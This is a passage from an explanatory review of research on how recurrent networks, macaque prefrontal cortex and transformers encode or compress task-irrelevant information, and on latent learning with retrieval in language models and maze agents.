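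To test whether the networks use these encodings, Lei and colleagues took trials in which the two objects matched and pushed the hidden state for the first object across the boundary between two values of the relevant feature. The network became much less likely to answer "match", but the probability of "non-match" hardly changed, and the probability of "no action", the response for steps with nothing to compare, rose. If the edit had only replaced one remembered value with another, "non-match" should have become more likely. The relevant directions affect the output, but the edit may also have disturbed the network's record of when to respond. The researchers ran this test only on relevant features, so it doesn't show whether irrelevant ones influence the answer.

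### Evidence that enters but does not accumulate

Irrelevant information can also reach a memory system at nearly full strength and leave no lasting trace in the decision. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, found this in two macaques that watched a cloud of moving coloured dots. A cue indicated whether to judge the main direction of motion or the main colour, and the monkeys answered by looking at one of two targets. The researchers pooled recordings from 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-neuron sites in and around a prefrontal area that helps control eye movements.

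They used regression to find the directions in which motion, colour and the monkey's choice changed the activity of the whole population. Motion affected the activity only somewhat less when the monkeys were judging colour than when they were judging motion, which suggests that the brain did not filter out irrelevant motion before it reached this area. Strong irrelevant motion shifted the activity further along the motion direction than relevant motion of medium strength did, although only the relevant motion had much influence on the choice.

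The shifts along the motion and colour directions had faded by the time the dots disappeared. Activity along the choice direction built up while the dots were visible and remained afterwards. This pattern was clear for motion in both monkeys but for colour in only one, because in the other the colour signal closely resembled the choice signal.

Mante and colleagues then trained a recurrent network on a similar task, with motion and colour inputs that were equally strong whichever one was relevant. The network developed a line of states along which its activity could rest, so that it could store the evidence gathered so far. Near this line its behaviour is approximately linear, and the lasting effect of a brief input b is

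lasting change = (s·b) r

Here r is the direction of the line, and s is what Mante and colleagues call the selection vector. The cue changes s but leaves b and r almost the same. An input has no lasting effect if it is perpendicular to s.

A hidden state of three numbers, one each for choice, motion and colour, can do this. When motion is relevant, half of the motion signal moves into the choice number at each step and the other half stays. The colour signal also halves at each step, but none of it moves into choice. This gives r = (1, 0, 0) and s = (1, 1, 0). After a brief pulse of 1 in both motion and colour, the state changes as follows.

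| Steps after the pulse | Motion | Colour | Choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

When colour is relevant, s becomes (1, 0, 1) and the colour signal moves into choice instead. The motion and colour numbers are equally strong at every step and only the choice number differs, so comparing motion with colour would not show which feature the system is using.

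### Compression, and a dispute over the same recordings

Flesch, Juechems and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion in *Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks*. They taught people to decide whether to plant a tree in one of two virtual gardens. Success depended on how leafy the tree was in one garden and on how many branches it had in the other. They then scanned 31 participants' brains during the task.

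In early visual cortex, a linear classifier could decode each feature whether or not it was relevant. In three areas of frontal and parietal cortex, it could decode the relevant feature, but its decoding of the irrelevant one was not statistically significant. Consistent with this, trees that differed only in the irrelevant feature produced relatively similar activity patterns. Flesch and colleagues call this compression. Some trace of the irrelevant feature may have remained in one frontal area, where the p-value was 0.0275 against a corrected threshold of 0.0125.

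They also trained small networks to report either the horizontal or the vertical position of a blob, depending on a cue. The hidden layer encoded both positions regardless of the cue when the starting weights were large, but mostly the relevant one when they were small. The networks with small starting weights took up to ten times as long to learn but handled noisy inputs better. Up to about 60% of their hidden units responded in only one of the two tasks, because the cue for the other task pushed the units' input below zero, where a ReLU outputs zero. Penalizing large weights had much the same effect as starting with small ones.

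Flesch and colleagues then reanalysed the monkey recordings and found compression there too, in the one monkey they focused on. A classifier could decode the relevant feature from activity 300 to 600 milliseconds after the dots appeared, but not the irrelevant one. Earlier in the trial, the activity reflected both features. (Flesch and colleagues later corrected their figures for the monkeys, in which they had swapped the labels for colour and motion.)

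The two groups resolved much of the disagreement together in *Are task representations gated in macaque prefrontal cortex?* (Flesch, Mante and colleagues, 2023). They point out that their two analyses defined the inputs differently. Mante and colleagues had described colour by whether it favoured the left or right target on a given trial. Flesch and colleagues had described it as red or green, and the positions of the red and green targets switched at random.

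More importantly, the reanalysis did not separate the motion signal from the eye movement. When motion was relevant, leftward motion always called for a look to the left, so the two signals occurred together. When colour was relevant, leftward motion was followed by a look to the left only half of the time. Suppose reversing the motion always shifts the activity by 1, and reversing the eye movement shifts it by 3 in a perpendicular direction. On correct trials, the average states for left and right motion would then be √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2, apart when motion is relevant, but only 1 apart when it is irrelevant, because the eye movements average out. Motion would appear compressed to less than a third, although its encoding hasn't changed.

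Mante and colleagues had avoided this problem by measuring only the part of the motion signal perpendicular to the choice signal. Simulations with uncompressed inputs also produced the apparent compression that the reanalysis had found. The eye-movement signal grows during the trial, which could help explain why the compression appeared late. The joint note concludes that the monkey data fit largely uncompressed inputs. This problem does not affect the human results, because the buttons for "plant" and "don't plant" switched at random and so could not be confused with either feature of the tree. The remaining difference could be due to the species, brain area, stimuli, or the use of brain scans instead of recordings from neurons.

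Inputs described as "largely" uncompressed could still be somewhat weakened. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* (Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani, 2024) fitted two kinds of linear model to the recordings. In one, the inputs stayed the same and the cue changed how the population processed them, as in the 2013 network. In the other, the processing stayed the same and the cue changed the inputs. Both fitted equally well. In the main monkey, the second model made the irrelevant input weaker than the relevant one by 38% for motion and 22% for colour, and also slightly changed the inputs' directions. We therefore can't tell from these recordings whether the brain weakens irrelevant inputs a little before they reach the prefrontal cortex, but in both models most of the irrelevant signal reaches it. *Prefrontal cortex exhibits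 multidimensional dynamic encoding during decision-making* (Aoi, Mante and Pillow, 2020) likewise found that the area encodes both relevant and irrelevant sensory information.

### Facts a model can recite but not use

Weights store information for much longer than a hidden state does, but they may store it in a form that suits only the task the network learned it on. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) compares this with experiments on rats that began in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When the experimenters later put them back hungry or thirsty, the rats went quickly to what they needed. They had learned where the food and water were while this was still irrelevant to them, which psychologists call latent learning.

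Lampinen and colleagues argue that networks usually fail to do this. They expect the following results from a language model that has learned from the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle".

| Question | Sentence in the prompt | Sentence only in training |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

To answer the second question from memory, the model has to recall the fact and reverse a relation. It can do each of these separately.

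To test this, they trained transformers from scratch on made-up facts about 1,000 entities, such as "dax are fiercer than fep", which implies "fep are meeker than dax". The training data included 20,000 facts in the forward direction and the reversals of all but 200 of them. An eighth of the training sequences contained a fact and its reversal together. The models could recall those 200 facts in the forward direction, and they could reverse a fact given in the prompt, but their accuracy on the 200 missing reversals was close to zero.

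A second experiment shows more clearly that a model can recall information but fail to use it. The experiment used 4,096 codebooks, each assigning a code symbol to each of 40 input symbols. Some training sequences gave a codebook's name and its full table, some gave the name and an encoded message, and some gave all three. For certain codebooks, some entries appeared in the table but never in a message. The model could recite the whole table when given the name. It could also encode messages that needed these entries if the table was in the prompt, and it could encode messages that used only other entries without the table. But it almost always failed when a message needed the unused entries and the table was absent.

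A simple linear memory shows how weights can contain a fact that the network can't retrieve. Let d and f be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that stand for "dax" and "fep". To learn that "dax" leads to "fep", the memory stores the matrix

M = f dᵀ

Given d, the matrix returns Md = f(dᵀd) = f, the right answer. Given f, it returns Mf = f(dᵀf) = 0. The matrix contains the reversed fact, because its transpose gives Mᵀf = d, but the network only multiplies by M. Training on the forward fact does not push the network to store the reverse. The same probably applies to a transformer, although its weights are far more complicated.

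When both names are in the prompt, attention can find "fep" and copy "dax" in either direction. Lampinen and colleagues therefore gave other models an oracle that placed three to seven training texts in the prompt, depending on the experiment. One contained the necessary fact and the rest were irrelevant. The oracle also retrieved texts during training, but the models did not have to predict them. These models did very well on both the missing reversals and the unused code entries. Supplying only irrelevant texts did not help with the reversals, and neither did training ordinary models with much larger batches, so the benefit came from the content of the retrieved text.

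Models can still infer some facts from their weights alone, even when those facts are not stated in the training data. In a test with more natural sentences, models without retrieval did fairly well when they could rely on associations. For example, if most birds in the data have wings, a model can guess that eagles have them too. When the researchers removed most of these cues, accuracy fell, and retrieval helped somewhat but much less than it had with the made-up facts and the codebooks.

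### Walking past an object without learning the way to it

The navigation experiment is closer to the one with rats. An agent moved through mazes with 20 objects each and saw only the five-by-five block of squares around it. In each maze, 15 of the objects served as goals during training. The other five, a different set in each maze, were never goals, although the agent often passed them. The test was whether the agent could find these five when told to.

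Lampinen and colleagues trained two groups of agents. One learned by trial and error from images in 3,072 mazes, some much more common than others, and pursued five goals in a row in each episode. The other learned to imitate the best routes through 100 mazes drawn as text characters. Both groups also had to reconstruct or predict what they saw, so they could not meet the training objective while ignoring the objects they passed.

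Even so, agents in both groups were much worse at finding these five objects than at finding familiar goals from new starting points. Retrieving earlier episodes from the same maze improved their results significantly, but they still did far worse than on familiar goals. Some successes without retrieval probably involved no memory, because an agent can find an object just by exploring.

The agents in these experiments relied heavily on the oracle. For the imitating agents, it supplied only routes through the right maze that included the goal object, and the researchers found that the routes also had to start at or near the agent's current position. These agents still had to work out a path, but they didn't have to search their past for a useful episode. The trial-and-error agents had a disadvantage, because their retrieved memories were hidden states saved during the episode, and the network's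 weights had changed since then. The results therefore show that agents can use the right episode for a new purpose, but not how well they could find it on their own.

### How variety in training affects what is usable

Retrieval worked well only when the model had practiced using its context flexibly during training. When Lampinen and colleagues removed the sequences that contained both a fact and its reversal, accuracy on the missing reversals was only about 12% even with the oracle, and it was about 6% in a similar test with codebooks. Trial-and-error agents also failed to find the unfamiliar objects when they pursued one goal per episode instead of five, or when they were trained on 100 mazes instead of 3,072. In all these cases the relevant episode was available, but the network had not learned to use it for a different task.

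Variety in training also mattered for the recurrent networks in the N-back experiments, which encoded all three features well only if each had been relevant at some point during training. Variety helped the language models less. Learning 19,800 reversals taught them how to reverse a fact in the prompt, but they still couldn't reverse the other 200 from memory.

The difference probably comes from what training has to store. A recurrent network uses the same weights to compute a new hidden state for every object it is shown. If those weights encode location, identity and category, they will do so for any similar object, whichever feature the current task needs. Training a language model instead stores each fact separately in the weights, in a form that depends on the questions the model had to answer about that fact, so practice with other facts doesn't make it reversible.

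Training on varied tasks doesn't guarantee that a network keeps irrelevant features in its hidden state either. Flesch and colleagues trained all their networks on both tasks, but those with small starting weights still compressed whichever feature the cue made irrelevant. These networks received the image and the cue together, so the task didn't require memory. Lei and colleagues also gave their networks the task with each picture, but they set the starting weights by a standard method and measured decodability instead of distances. Their networks may therefore have compressed the irrelevant features without making them undecodable. Varying the starting weights in the N-back networks and measuring both decodability and distances would show how far the two results differ.

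For facts stored in weights, developers can add the missing variety to the training data by hand, for example by including the reversal of every fact. Lampinen and colleagues note that developers must then guess in advance which questions will matter. Retrieval postpones that decision until someone asks a question, but the system then has to find the right episode among everything it has stored, a step the oracle performed.
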